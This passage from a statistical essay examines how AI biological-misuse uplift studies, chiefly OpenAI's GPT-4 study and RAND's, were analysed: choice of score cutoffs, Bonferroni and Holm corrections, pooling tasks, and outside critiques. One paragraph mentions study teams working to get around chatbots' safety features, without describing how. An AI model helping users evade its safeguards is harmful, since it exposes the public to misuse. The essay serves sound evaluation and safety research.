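When no plan passes the cutoff, the comparison also gives little information about how rare success is. Eight of the regular teams had a chatbot. If each had a 31% chance of producing a plan that was likely to succeed, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did. Zero successes in eight attempts is therefore compatible with an alarmingly high success rate. Walsh thinks RAND's conclusion that language models don't increase the risk of an attack by a non-state actor may overstate its results because the study tested only planning.

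The scores did show a difference that a pass rate would have hidden. Partway through, the researchers noticed some teams struggling to get around the chatbots' safety features, so they added a team with a lot of experience of language models. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding regular teams. The evaluators judged its plan no more likely to succeed than anyone else's, so at that cutoff all the teams would have looked the same. Mouton and colleagues took the gap in scores as a sign that a team's make-up mattered more than access to a model, but with only one such team, the result is suggestive at best.

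Walsh adds that plans can fail for very different reasons, and that comparing those reasons could help people design safeguards. When no plan passes, that comparison is probably more useful than any test of the pass rates.

### Choosing a cutoff after seeing the scores

An analyst who tries several cutoffs and reports the one with the smallest p-value will find effects that don't exist. Suppose two arms of 25 people produce the following results on one task. The numbers are invented, and the p-values come from a one-sided Fisher's exact test.

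| Cutoff | Passes without the model | Passes with the model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 11 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 4 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 1 | 6 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.24 |

The model arm did better in all four rows, but the difference is statistically significant only at the cutoff of 9, and only barely. An analyst who reports only that cutoff can write that six times as many people passed with the model, and that the difference is significant, without mentioning that the other three differences are not.

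With a single cutoff chosen in advance, a one-sided alpha of 0.05 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. Four independent tests would have a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Tests at four cutoffs are correlated because they use the same scores, so the chance is lower. It is about 15%, three times the intended rate, in large arms where 50%, 30%, 10% and 4% of people pass at the four cutoffs. In small arms, Fisher's test is conservative enough to offset much of this inflation, but a t-test on people's total passes is not.

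Choosing the cutoff with the smallest p-value also tends to inflate the estimated effect, even when the model has a real one. Random variation makes the model arm look better at some cutoffs than at others, and the smallest p-value usually comes from a cutoff where chance favored that arm. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei warn that a cutoff chosen from the data as "optimal" leads to "serious bias". They were writing about cutoffs on variables used to predict an outcome, such as a blood measurement, but the same mechanism applies to cutoffs on the outcome itself.

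Studies of tumor markers, substances that help predict how a cancer will develop, can use very different cutoffs for the same marker. Altman, McShane and colleagues (2012), in *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, cite a review of one marker in bladder cancer in which the cutoffs for a positive result ranged from 1% to 75%. Such a range makes studies hard to compare and gives researchers many chances to find a cutoff that produces a good result. Altman and colleagues ask researchers to report each cutoff and how they chose it, especially when they tried many.

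In a misuse study, a developer that wants to release its model may instead be tempted to find no uplift, and a very strict cutoff almost guarantees that finding. If only two people score a 10, no result at that cutoff can be significant, so "no significant increase in fully successful plans" would be true whatever effect the model had. OpenAI points out that for a tripwire, a missed danger may be far worse than a false alarm.

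OpenAI deserves credit for reporting all four cutoffs and for saying that the two strictest were uninformative. It doesn't say whether it chose 8 before or after seeing the scores. The result was not significant at either 7 or 8, so OpenAI clearly didn't choose 8 to produce a significant effect. But readers would trust the cutoff more if they knew when and why OpenAI picked it.

An analyst who has no good reason to prefer one cutoff can still test several of them fairly. The analyst calculates the p-value at every cutoff in the real data and keeps the smallest, then repeats this thousands of times with the arm labels randomly shuffled. The share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the smallest from the real data is a valid p-value for the whole search, because every shuffle goes through the same search over cutoffs.

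### What to settle in advance

A cutoff with a clear meaning may be a poor one statistically. On OpenAI's scale, the cutoff with a clear meaning is 10, but the best cutoff under the formula is the score that about half the people reach without the model. Lowering the cutoff to gain power also changes the question, because plans that nobody would expect to work then count as passes.

Stroke researchers face the same conflict. They often measure recovery on a seven-point disability scale, on which lower scores are better, and split it into good and bad outcomes. Taylor-Rowan, Wilson and colleagues explain in *Functional Assessment for Acute Stroke Trials* (2018) that the best place to split the scale depends on the patients. A score of 3 or less may count as good in a trial of major surgery to relieve pressure on the brain, but only 0 or 1 would in a trial of a drug for minor strokes. The choice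 of cutoff also affects how many patients a trial needs.

Uplift researchers have less freedom than stroke researchers to adjust the cutoff to the participants. The same disability can reasonably count as a good result for one stroke patient and a bad one for another, but a plan that would work is equally dangerous whether an expert or a student wrote it. Using a lower cutoff for students would give a fuller comparison of their study arms, though a pass would no longer mean the same thing for students and experts.

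It makes sense to choose the cutoff for its meaning and then check whether the study has enough people to support it. A small pilot with the internet alone would show roughly how many people pass without help. Because nobody in the pilot has the model, the analyst can't choose a cutoff based on how good or bad it makes the model look. If 20% pass, the study would probably need about twice as many people as a comparison of full scores. If 1% pass, matching what OpenAI's 25 people per arm could show on the full scale would take about 350 per arm, or 1,400 people across both cohorts. OpenAI had kept its study to 100 people partly to limit how many researched dangerous material, so a formal test at a cutoff of 10 wasn't feasible. It could still report how many people scored a 10 in each arm.

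## Testing each task separately or all tasks together

Testing each of the five tasks in OpenAI's study separately shows where a model helps, while pooling them into one total requires only one test. The choice therefore affects how strong the evidence must be for a result to count as significant.

### Why more tests mean more false alarms

If a model makes no difference to anything, two independent tests at an alpha of 0.05 both correctly find nothing 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, or about 90%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10%. For *m* independent tests,

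chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − α)^m

The chance is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 92% for 50.

As with tests at several cutoffs, correlation lowers these figures. People who write a good plan for one task probably tend to write good plans for the others too, so a lucky random assignment can affect several tasks at once. If the correlation between tasks is 0.3, five tests have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, instead of 23%.

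Under the Bonferroni correction, each of ten tests has an alpha of 0.005, or a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. However the tests are related, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the ten chances, which is 5%.

A stricter alpha reduces power. With 25 people per arm, the smallest observed difference that is significant in a one-sided t-test rises from 0.47 standard deviations at an alpha of 0.05 to 0.76 at 0.005 and 0.92 at 0.001.

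AI evaluation has no established design standards for uplift studies, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that researchers borrow from fields such as clinical trials. Under the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a trial needs a correction if a good result on any one of several outcomes is enough to claim that the drug works, because the trial then has several chances to succeed by luck. If the drug must succeed on every outcome, the trial doesn't need this correction, but it has less power. A trial with 80% power on each of two independent outcomes has only 64% power to succeed on both, and with five such outcomes it would have 33% power to succeed on all of them.

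By the same reasoning, a tripwire needs a correction if any one significant result among 50 comparisons can set it off, but not if it depends on a single comparison. Without the correction, most harmless models would set off the 50-comparison tripwire.

### How many tests OpenAI corrected for

OpenAI ran its t-tests "across all metrics, for each task, and for each cohort". The report's text doesn't state the starting alpha or the number OpenAI divided it by to correct for multiple tests. Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests, so correcting for all of them would lower an alpha of 0.05 to 0.001. Correcting only for the ten accuracy tests would lower it to 0.005. If OpenAI corrected for each cohort separately, the divisor would be 25 for all metrics or five for accuracy alone.

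If experts with GPT-4 had scored 0.8 standard deviations higher on one task, the result would have been significant with a divisor of 10 but not 50.

A short table showing which tests were corrected together would have settled the question. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), which measured trust in experts and in human-AI teams, lists the outcomes in each "family", a group of tests that share one correction. One family has eight outcomes and another has three, and each is corrected separately.

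Whether all five metrics belong in one family is also debatable. Faster work or a task that feels easier is much weaker evidence of danger than a more accurate plan, yet correcting for all five metrics makes the limit for accuracy five times as strict. Because each added metric makes an effect harder to show, a drug company has a reason to keep its list of outcomes short, while a developer hoping to find no uplift has a reason to make it longer. Nothing suggests that OpenAI added metrics for this reason, but a reader should know how many tests the correction covered.

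*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes a framework for measuring harmful uplift, warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. It recommends that researchers report both raw and corrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. This seems a good rule, since readers who would correct for a different number of tests can then do so themselves. Dropping the correction is harder to defend when a study runs 50 tests, because at an alpha of 0.05 a model that gives no uplift would still produce 2.5 significant results on average.

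### Four readings of the accuracy scores

OpenAI reported four kinds of result for accuracy, depending on whether it kept the full scale and whether it combined the tasks.

| Scores | Tasks | Result | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale | Each tested separately | Not significant | Bonferroni, divisor not stated |
| Full scale | Total accuracy | Significant | None |
| Pass or fail | Each tested separately | Not significant | Not stated |
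| Pass or fail | Number of passes per person | Not significant, though with "moderately large" effects | Not stated |

The significant result appears only in footnote C of OpenAI's report. The analysis behind it both combines the tasks and drops the correction, so readers can't tell whether total accuracy would have stayed significant with a correction, or whether any single task would have been significant without one.

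The footnote gives no p-value. OpenAI might have singled out this analysis after seeing the data, so a p-value of 0.04 would be weak evidence, but one of 0.004 would be significant even after a correction for ten tests.

The footnote also doesn't name the cohort. It refers to "this difference" in the singular, but the sentence it is attached to gives two average gains, 0.25 points for the students and 0.88 for the experts. It probably refers to the experts' gain, or to the gain for both cohorts combined. With 25 people per arm, the students' gain would be significant only if the standard deviation of people's average scores were below about 0.53 points, which is very little variation on a ten-point scale. For the experts' gain, the standard deviation would only have to be below about 1.9 points.

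The result for the number of passes is also hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't state which alpha it used or whether the test was one-sided. By a common convention, a difference of 0.5 standard deviations is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. With 25 people per arm, an observed difference of 0.5 standard deviations has a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. If "moderately large" means at least 0.5 standard deviations, the difference in passes would have been significant in a one-sided test at 0.05, so OpenAI must have used a stricter alpha or a two-sided test.

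### Why combining tasks increases power

Averaging scores across several tasks keeps a real gain on every task the same size but cancels out some of the random variation, because someone who happens to do badly on one task may do well on the next.

Suppose scores on each of *k* tasks have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between any two tasks is *r*. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then 1 for each task. The variance of a person's total is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, because the *k* tasks contribute 1 each and every ordered pair of different tasks contributes *r*. Dividing the total by *k* to get an average divides the variance by *k*², so

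variance of the average = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average score is 2.2 / 5, or 0.44, and its standard deviation is about 0.66. If the model raises scores on every task by 0.4 standard deviations, the average also rises by 0.4. That is a gain of 0.4 / 0.66, or about 0.6 standard deviations, because averages vary less than scores on a single task.

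The table shows the approximate power of one-sided tests with 25 people per arm.

| Analysis | Alpha | Power on any given task | Chance that at least one of five tasks is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, no correction | 0.05 | 41% | 83% |
| Separate tests, corrected for 10 | 0.005 | 12% | 40% |
| Separate tests, corrected for 50 | 0.001 | 5% | 18% |

A single test on the average of the five tasks has 69% power at an alpha of 0.05. Separate tests without a correction are more likely to detect an effect, but if the model has no effect, they have a 19% chance of a false alarm, compared with 5% for the single test.

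The benefit of testing all tasks together depends on how correlated the task scores are. If they were uncorrelated, the same gain would equal 0.89 standard deviations and the power would be 94%. At a correlation of 0.6, the power would be 53%. If each person did equally well on all five tasks, the other four would add no information and the power would stay at 41%. OpenAI's text doesn't include the correlations between its tasks.

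Combining tasks can turn several unconvincing results into a convincing one. Suppose the experts gained 0.88 points on every task, the standard deviation on each task was 2 points and the correlation was 0.3. Tested separately, each task would have a p-value of about 0.06, so none would be significant even without a correction. The average over the five tasks would have a p-value of about 0.01.

OpenAI's results are therefore consistent with each other. If OpenAI divided alpha by ten and the gain was the same on every task, then for any standard deviation between about 1.2 and 2.8 points, total accuracy would be significant without a correction and no single task would be significant with one. Most of the standard deviations one would expect on a ten-point scale fall in that range.

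Counting passes before combining the tasks loses part of this benefit. If 20% of plans for each task pass without the model, the same gain of 0.4 standard deviations raises the pass rate to 33%. A test on the number of passes per person would then have about 56% power, compared with 69% for a test on the average score, and stricter cutoffs would reduce its power further.

### Combining tasks, metrics or cohorts

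An analyst can also combine metrics or cohorts, but each kind of pooling answers a different question.

Combining tasks is easiest to justify in OpenAI's study, because the same people did all five tasks and accuracy had the same ten-point scale and broad meaning throughout. The total measures how well someone plans across a range of tasks, but not whether one person could carry out a whole attack, since a high score on one stage could offset a failure on another. OpenAI also based the tasks on different processes so that nobody could join the answers together.

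Combining metrics is harder to justify because they measure different things in different units. Shorter times and lower difficulty ratings are improvements, so the analyst would have to reverse those scores and decide how many minutes are worth a point of accuracy. People with a chatbot may also score higher on completeness simply because they write down more of what they found. A significant result for all five metrics combined could come from any of them, so it would be hard to say what had improved.

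Combining the cohorts doubles the number of people, but the experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so the result would be an average effect of two models on two groups. It also might not give a smaller p-value. If people's average scores vary equally in both cohorts, the combined gain is about 0.57 points. With 50 people per arm, *t* is then about 9% lower than for the experts alone, because the students' small gain outweighs the benefit of the larger sample.

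An analyst who combines the cohorts should compare experts with experts and students with students, then average the two differences. Otherwise the gap in knowledge between the cohorts adds to the random variation and makes an effect harder to detect.

An analyst who combines tasks but tests several totals still needs a correction. Five metrics and two cohorts would give ten totals, so a Bonferroni correction would again set alpha at 0.005. If the analyst tested only accuracy, once per cohort, the correction would set alpha at 0.025.

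### When pooling hides an effect

A test on a total score has less power if the total includes outcomes that the model doesn't affect. Suppose a model raises accuracy and completeness by 0.4 standard deviations each and has no effect on the other three metrics. All five are put on a common scale, and the correlation between any two is 0.3. With 25 people per arm, a test on the average of accuracy and completeness has about 54% power. Adding the other three metrics lowers it to 21%, because they add random variation but no gain.

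Innovation scores were low in every arm of OpenAI's study. Whether including them makes an uplift harder to detect depends on how the analyst combines the scores. If everyone scores 1 for innovation, averaging it with accuracy halves both the gain in points and the spread, so *t* doesn't change. But if the low scores vary at random and the analyst rescales them to give innovation the same weight as accuracy, small, meaningless differences become as large as the differences in accuracy, and the uplift is harder to detect.

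The same problem arises if a model helps with only one task. If it raises scores on that task by one standard deviation and does nothing for the other four, the average across tasks rises by only 0.2 of a task's standard deviation. That is about 0.3 standard deviations of the averages, which gives a test on the average about 28% power. Testing the one task separately has 83% power at an alpha of 0.005 and 67% at 0.001. In this case, separate testing has more power than pooling, even with the strictest version of the Bonferroni correction.

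Yousefi, Gewily and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency of multivariate tests in trials in progressive supranuclear palsy*, found the same pattern when they simulated trials for a rare brain disease. They used ten items from a scale doctors use to rate the disease, and ran 10,000 simulated trials for each scenario, with 70 patients per group. The sum of the items had the highest power when the treatment improved all ten equally. When it improved only one item or one group of items, separate tests with a correction did better, because adding up the scores diluted the effect.

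The size of the difference partly reflects the scenarios Yousefi and colleagues chose. When the treatment affected a single item, they assumed an effect of 2.5 points on an item that mostly runs from 0 to 4, which almost any test on that item would detect. Still, they concluded that no single method is best for every pattern of effects.

Pooling can also fail if the analyst counts only people who succeed on every task. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used completion of all three core tasks as its main outcome. They planned for success rates of about 19% with the internet alone and 40% with AI models, but the actual rates were much lower. With so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. On one of the tasks, 69% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only arm (p = 0.059). An all-or-nothing outcome makes sense if an attacker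 needs every step, but it has both the low power of a strict cutoff and the dilution that comes from pooling.

In OpenAI's study, mean accuracy was higher with GPT-4 on almost every task in both cohorts, a pattern that suits pooling. But an analyst who picks the method to suit the pattern after seeing it is implicitly running more tests than the one reported. The analyst has to base the decision to pool on what the tasks measure, and make it before seeing the scores.

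### Naming one main result in advance

The simplest way to avoid a correction is to name one main outcome, the primary outcome, before the study begins. The FDA says a single primary outcome chosen in advance raises no problem of multiple tests. For a study like OpenAI's, the primary outcome could be the experts' total accuracy.

This approach assumes that researchers can choose the right outcome without seeing the data. If they name total accuracy and the model helps with only one task, they may miss the effect. The approach also requires them to record their choice. OpenAI doesn't say that it had named total accuracy in advance, and its wording, "if we only assessed total accuracy", describes an analysis it didn't adopt. Marcus argues that total accuracy was the obvious test all along. It is a natural choice, but so are several others, such as the number of tasks on which an expert scored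 at least 8.

A study with several secondary outcomes also has to decide whether to correct for multiple tests. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without a correction, reasoning that each task reflects a distinct skill. Among people who attended nearly every session, the models significantly improved success on one task, with a p-value of 0.025. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would have set the limit at 0.0125, so the result would not have been significant. Their reasoning works for a reader interested in one particular skill, but a reader who looks for uplift on any of the four tasks has four chances to find it by luck.

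The FDA is stricter. It recommends that the plan for controlling false alarms cover any secondary outcome meant to demonstrate an additional effect, but it exempts exploratory outcomes because researchers don't generally use them to support conclusions.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a pilot with volunteers that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. It recommends instead collecting detailed data at many points in a task to understand how AI changes what people do.

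Such data would be useful, and readers can learn little from OpenAI's scores alone about how GPT-4 helped. But a randomized comparison is still valid when people differ, though those differences are a reason to use larger samples or combine tasks. When a study has many measurements and no main outcome, readers can also easily pick out whichever difference looks most striking.

### Holm's method and its relatives

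If researchers want a conclusion about each task, Holm's method is a better choice than Bonferroni. It gives the same protection against false alarms and, like Bonferroni, makes no assumption about how the tests are related, but it can find more effects. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with alpha divided by the number of tests. If that p-value is significant, the analyst compares the next one with alpha divided by the number of tests that remain, and continues until a p-value fails.

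Suppose five tasks have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. Bonferroni compares all of them with 0.01, so only the smallest is significant. Holm's method works as follows:

1. 0.004 is below 0.05 / 5, or 0.01, so it is significant.
2. 0.012 is below 0.05 / 4, or 0.0125, so it is significant.
3. 0.015 is below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017, so it is significant.
4. 0.03 is above 0.05 / 2, or 0.025, so the process stops.

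Holm's method finds three effects where Bonferroni finds one, but it would not have changed OpenAI's result. Its first step is the same as the Bonferroni test, so if no p-value passes Bonferroni, none passes Holm.

Hochberg's method uses the same limits as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. If all five p-values were 0.04, Hochberg's method would find all five significant, because the largest is below 0.05, while Bonferroni and Holm would find none. This makes it suitable for a model that helps a little with every task. The FDA warns that Hochberg's method controls false alarms only under certain conditions, such as when the tests are independent or, in some cases, positively correlated. Scores for the same person on several similar tasks are probably positively correlated, so the assumption is plausible for OpenAI's tasks.

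The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, allowing some false alarms in return for more power. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* uses it as the main correction and Holm's method as a stricter check. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is useful for finding tasks that deserve a closer look. If a model has no effect on any task, the method keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below alpha, provided the tests are independent or positively correlated in a suitable way. But if the model helps with some tasks, the chance of a false alarm on one of the others can rise above alpha, so the method is less suitable for firm conclusions about particular tasks.

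### O'Brien's global tests

A global test checks whether the model improves results across the tasks as a whole. It gives one p-value, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but it can't show which task improved. The best-known versions come from P. C. O'Brien's *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints* (1984).

His rank-sum test suits ordinal scores. The analyst ranks all 50 people in a cohort on each task, from 1 for the worst plan to 50 for the best, and adds up each person's five ranks. Someone who ranks 40th, 35th, 28th, 44th and 31st gets a total of 178, while the cohort average is 127.5. The analyst then compares the totals between the two arms, for example with a t-test.

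Ranking prevents one task from dominating the result. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points on one task and 1 point on each of the other four. If scores on the tasks are uncorrelated, the first task accounts for 9/13, or about 69%, of the variance of the raw total. With ranks, all five tasks have about the same influence, but a difference in ranks is harder to interpret than a gain of 0.88 points.

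Two other versions combine the t-statistics from the separate tasks. Ordinary least squares (OLS) gives every task equal weight. Generalised least squares (GLS) gives less weight to tasks that are highly correlated with the others, because they add less new information. GLS can be unreliable in small studies. Yousefi and colleagues found that it produced too many false alarms in some simulations, including those with 35 people per arm, and that some weights came out negative, which means that improvement on those tasks counts as evidence against the treatment. With 25 people per arm, OLS or the rank-sum test would be safer than GLS. In O'Brien's own simulations, the rank-sum test had relatively good power and kept false alarms close to the intended rate, and *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints* recommends it for general use.

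These tests work best if the model improves every task by a similar amount. *A prediction‐based test for multiple endpoints* explains that O'Brien assumed the same effect on every outcome, measured in standard deviations. If that assumption is wrong, the test may miss a real effect, though it doesn't give more false positives when the model has no effect. *A rank-based test for comparison of multidimensional outcomes* notes that improved versions of the rank-sum test can also lose power when a treatment improves some outcomes and worsens others. These tests could therefore miss the effect of a model that helps people with four tasks and misleads them on a fifth.

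A hierarchical model falls between separate tests and a single total. It estimates an effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards their average, which assumes that the effects on different tasks are related.

Researchers can also combine these methods by fixing an order in advance. The FDA describes a procedure where each test uses the full alpha, but the analyst moves on to the next only if the previous one is significant. An uplift study could first test the experts' total accuracy at 0.05 and, if that is significant, apply Holm's method to the five tasks to find out where the model helped. The chance of any false alarm stays at or below 5%. But if the total is not significant, the analyst can't claim an effect on any single task, however large it looks.

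In either case, the analyst should report the result for every task. The FDA considers this important for scores made up of several parts, because a significant total may come mostly from one of them. In a misuse study, a large gain on one task is worth following up even if it can't count as a finding. Researchers could repeat that task with new participants and test it alone, without correcting for multiple tests.

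## Checking what outside critics concluded from the same scores

Marcus published his critique after outlets such as Bloomberg reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk. He thought the study should leave readers "more worried than comforted". He accepted OpenAI's experiment as a reasonable start but objected to how the company analysed and described the results.

The strongest version of Marcus's argument is that a single comparison of total accuracy would have answered OpenAI's question, which was whether a language model makes people's plans more accurate. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average and did better on every task, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the single comparison would have been significant. Instead, OpenAI ran many comparisons and applied a correction designed for researchers who search through data for any pattern they can find. Marcus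 calls this the opposite of p-hacking, which means trying many tests to make a weak result look significant. He assumes the mistake was innocent, but OpenAI itself says that missing a real danger may be far worse than a false alarm, so this is the worse kind of mistake.

### Whether accuracy needed a correction

Marcus argues that the study had one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate, and that a single planned question needs no correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's choices support him, because it mentioned only accuracy in its headline and used one-sided tests, which meant it had already decided which direction mattered.

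But a clear question still allows several tests, because it doesn't settle which cohort to test or whether to compare scores or passes. It also seems very likely that OpenAI would have treated a large, significant gain in completeness as a warning. If so, testing completeness added another chance of a false alarm.

A reasonable compromise would be to correct for four tests (total accuracy and total completeness in each cohort), which sets the significance threshold at 0.0125. The experts' gain in accuracy would then be significant if the standard deviation of people's average scores was below about 1.3 points. Without the correction, the limit would be about 1.9 points.

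Marcus also says that the Bonferroni correction suits uncorrelated tests, and scores on the five tasks are probably correlated. If the correlation between tasks is 0.5, a Bonferroni correction for five tests holds the chance of a false alarm to about 4% instead of the intended 5%. That makes the correction slightly too strict, but correlation alone would seldom change whether a result is significant.

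Marcus is right that correcting for all 50 comparisons would be too strict a test of the study's main question. But dropping the correction altogether would be fair only if OpenAI had named total accuracy in advance, and nothing in its report suggests that it did. Marcus sensibly recommends that a follow-up include what the first study lacked, a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test (one the researchers record publicly in advance).

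### What a pooled test would have shown

Marcus writes that a simple t-test on all the accuracy scores together would be significant, "as Footnote C implies". He did no new calculation, so his claim depends entirely on the footnote.

The other published results hardly narrow down the missing p-value. If the footnote refers to the experts and OpenAI divided alpha by ten, no single task can have shown a gain of more than about 0.76 standard deviations, because none was significant. If all five gains were just below that limit and the correlation between tasks was 0.3, the experts' average across tasks would have risen by about 1.15 of its own standard deviations, with a p-value of about 0.0001.

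A friend with statistical expertise told Marcus that an analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) would almost certainly show a "massively significant" effect. The friend expected this because nine of the ten comparisons, five tasks in each of two cohorts, went the same way, but that count doesn't show how large the differences were. An ANCOVA compares the arms after adjusting for another known characteristic of each participant. If that characteristic has a correlation of 0.5 with people's scores, the adjustment raises *t* by about 15%. OpenAI recorded how often people had used language models before but found that this had no effect on mean accuracy, so adjusting for it would probably have helped little.

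Marcus describes the 0.88 points as an average "across 5 different measures", but it is an average over five tasks on one metric, accuracy. His wording could lead readers to think that GPT-4 had helped with everything OpenAI measured, although innovation, time and difficulty showed no clear improvement. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument for pooling accuracy scores, but it matters for anyone who wants to use the friend's weighted sum of "the five dependent variables", because summing the five metrics could easily hide a gain in accuracy.

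Marcus also complains that OpenAI reported neither the p-value nor the test it used. The appendix now lists the one-sided t-test, the Mann-Whitney test and Barnard's exact test, and has a table of effect sizes and p-values for the number of tasks each person passed. If the appendix was shorter when he wrote, his complaint was fair at the time. Part of it still stands, because the report's text doesn't give the number that matters most in this dispute, the p-value for total accuracy.

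Journalists also noticed the footnote. The blog post *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* quotes a news report's statement that GPT-4 gave all participants a "statistically significant" advantage in total accuracy. The quoted passage omits the footnote's condition that the result is significant only if total accuracy is the sole test. It also applies the result to "all participants", though the footnote doesn't specify a cohort.

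### Five tasks out of five

Marcus points out that experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks. He compares this to flipping five coins and getting all tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 0.03. He writes that the result is significant "even by that crude measure".

The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the five results are not independent, as coin flips are. If random assignment happened to put stronger experts in the model arm, that arm could lead on every task even if GPT-4 didn't help.

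If scores follow bell curves and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that all five differences between the arms favor the model is exactly 1 in 6. Each task's difference is then the sum of two parts that vary equally, one shared by all the tasks and one specific to that task. All five differences favor the model only if the shared part outweighs the most unfavorable of the five specific parts. The chance of this is the same as the chance that one particular number is the largest of six random numbers of the same kind, and each of the six is equally likely to be the largest.

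Assuming GPT-4 has no effect, the table gives this chance for three correlations, along with the chance that at least nine of the ten comparisons in both cohorts favor the model.

| Correlation between tasks | All five expert tasks favor the model | At least nine of ten comparisons favor the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 93 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 12 |

The nine-in-ten count is better evidence than the one Marcus chose, because the experts and the students were different people, so chance results in one cohort couldn't affect the other. It also includes both cohorts, not just the one with the better record. If five out of five in either cohort would have supported his argument, the chance of at least one cohort reaching it would be 31% at a correlation of 0.5.

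Marcus makes the coin argument while discussing the cutoff of 8, so he may be counting passes. Unlike average scores, pass counts can easily tie between the two arms. If a tenth of plans pass in each arm, the arms tie on about one task in five, which makes five straight wins for the model less likely. The chance is about 1 in 90 if the tasks are independent and roughly 1 in 20 if the underlying scores have a correlation of 0.5. This makes his argument stronger for passes than for averages, though pass rates differed between tasks and these figures are approximate.

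GPT-4 coming out ahead on all five tasks is still some evidence of uplift. If GPT-4 raised scores on every task by 0.4 standard deviations and the correlation between tasks was 0.3, all five comparisons would favor it about 72% of the time, roughly seven times as often as if it had no effect. If the tasks were independent, the ratio would be about 21. But this evidence doesn't add much to a significant result for total accuracy, because both come from the same scores, and a model arm with a much higher total will usually be ahead on most tasks.

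### Four passes against one

The critique's most striking claim is that experts were "four times more likely to succeed" at the formulation task with GPT-4. Marcus found it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the media had mentioned this. Four of 25 experts passed with GPT-4, and one of 25 passed without it. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in GPT-4's favor in about one study in six.

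The usual approximation gives the ratio a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 33, although it is rough with so few passes. The counts are therefore consistent with a model that halves the number of high-scoring plans or one that multiplies it by 30.

Formulation was also one of five tasks, and Marcus doesn't give counts for the other four. Suppose a tenth of plans pass on each task, with or without the model. Each task then has about a 6% chance of showing at least four passes with the model and at most one without it. If the five tasks are independent, the chance that at least one shows such a split is about 28%. Correlation between the tasks would lower this somewhat.

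The word "succeed" overstates what the four experts did, because they scored at least 8 and OpenAI reserved 10 for successful completion. Marcus also describes them as getting at least eight of ten "correct". That makes the scale sound like a ten-question quiz and leaves out the rule about missed early steps.

His most memorable figure depends, awkwardly, on a cutoff he considers arbitrary. But he draws a modest conclusion from it, that the result is "eye-opening enough to merit serious followup", and the counts support that.

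### Whether the study showed no effect

Marcus's last statistical argument is that a non-significant result can't prove a model has no effect. He is right, but this applies more to the press coverage than to the study, because OpenAI called the uplift inconclusive and never said GPT-4 had no effect.

The disputed footnote can be used to limit the size of the effect, though no data can prove that an effect is exactly zero. If the footnote refers to the experts and a one-sided alpha of 0.05, a significant gain means that the lower end of the 90% confidence interval is above zero. The interval for a t-test is symmetrical around the observed gain, so its upper end must be below twice that gain, or 1.76 points. If the gain in total accuracy was significant, the same scores are therefore evidence against an average gain of two points or more.

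The upper limit of 1.76 points on a ten-point scale gives some statistical support to "at most a mild uplift", provided that a gain of that size counts as mild. The limit applies only to the average across tasks and people, so a gain of three points on one task, or of five points for a few experts, would be compatible with it.

Marcus adds that he doubts there would be any question about significance with a larger sample. Walsh notes that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants. Both statements are true if the differences stay the same. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a gain of 0.88 on a single task would become significant at about 65 people per arm, before any correction. But nobody knows whether a larger study would find the same gain. If GPT-4 had no effect, the gain would probably shrink towards zero.

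### Readers who took the study as reassuring

Some readers went further than OpenAI in concluding that the models had little effect. An early summary on an online discussion forum said the study's results were similar to those of RAND's study, which the writer took to show that language models had no effect. The summary acknowledged that the sample was too small to detect small effects but concluded that current models "don't have a strong effect" on people's ability to create such weapons.

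In a note added later about Marcus's critique, the writer said that methods "like the t-test" would have given significant results. But OpenAI did use t-tests, and none gave a significant result. The analysis in the footnote differed in testing a total score instead of separate tasks and in using a different alpha. Someone who read only the note would think that OpenAI had picked an unusual test.

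A commenter on the same post pointed out that experts using only the internet didn't seem to do notably better than students using only the internet. People with doctorates in biology ought to write better biological plans than people who have taken a course or two. If they don't, perhaps the tasks measure how well someone searches the web, or the samples were too small to show the gap. The summary's writer suggested that the tasks might instead have needed knowledge so specialised that a general biologist lacks it too.

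Researchers often check a new scale by seeing whether it separates groups that ought to differ. OpenAI partly addresses this by saying that GPT-4 brought students up to the experts' baseline on two of the five tasks, which implies that experts with the internet alone had been ahead on those tasks. The students were also better educated than OpenAI had intended, which would narrow the gap. With only 25 people in each group, the comparison could easily miss a real gap.

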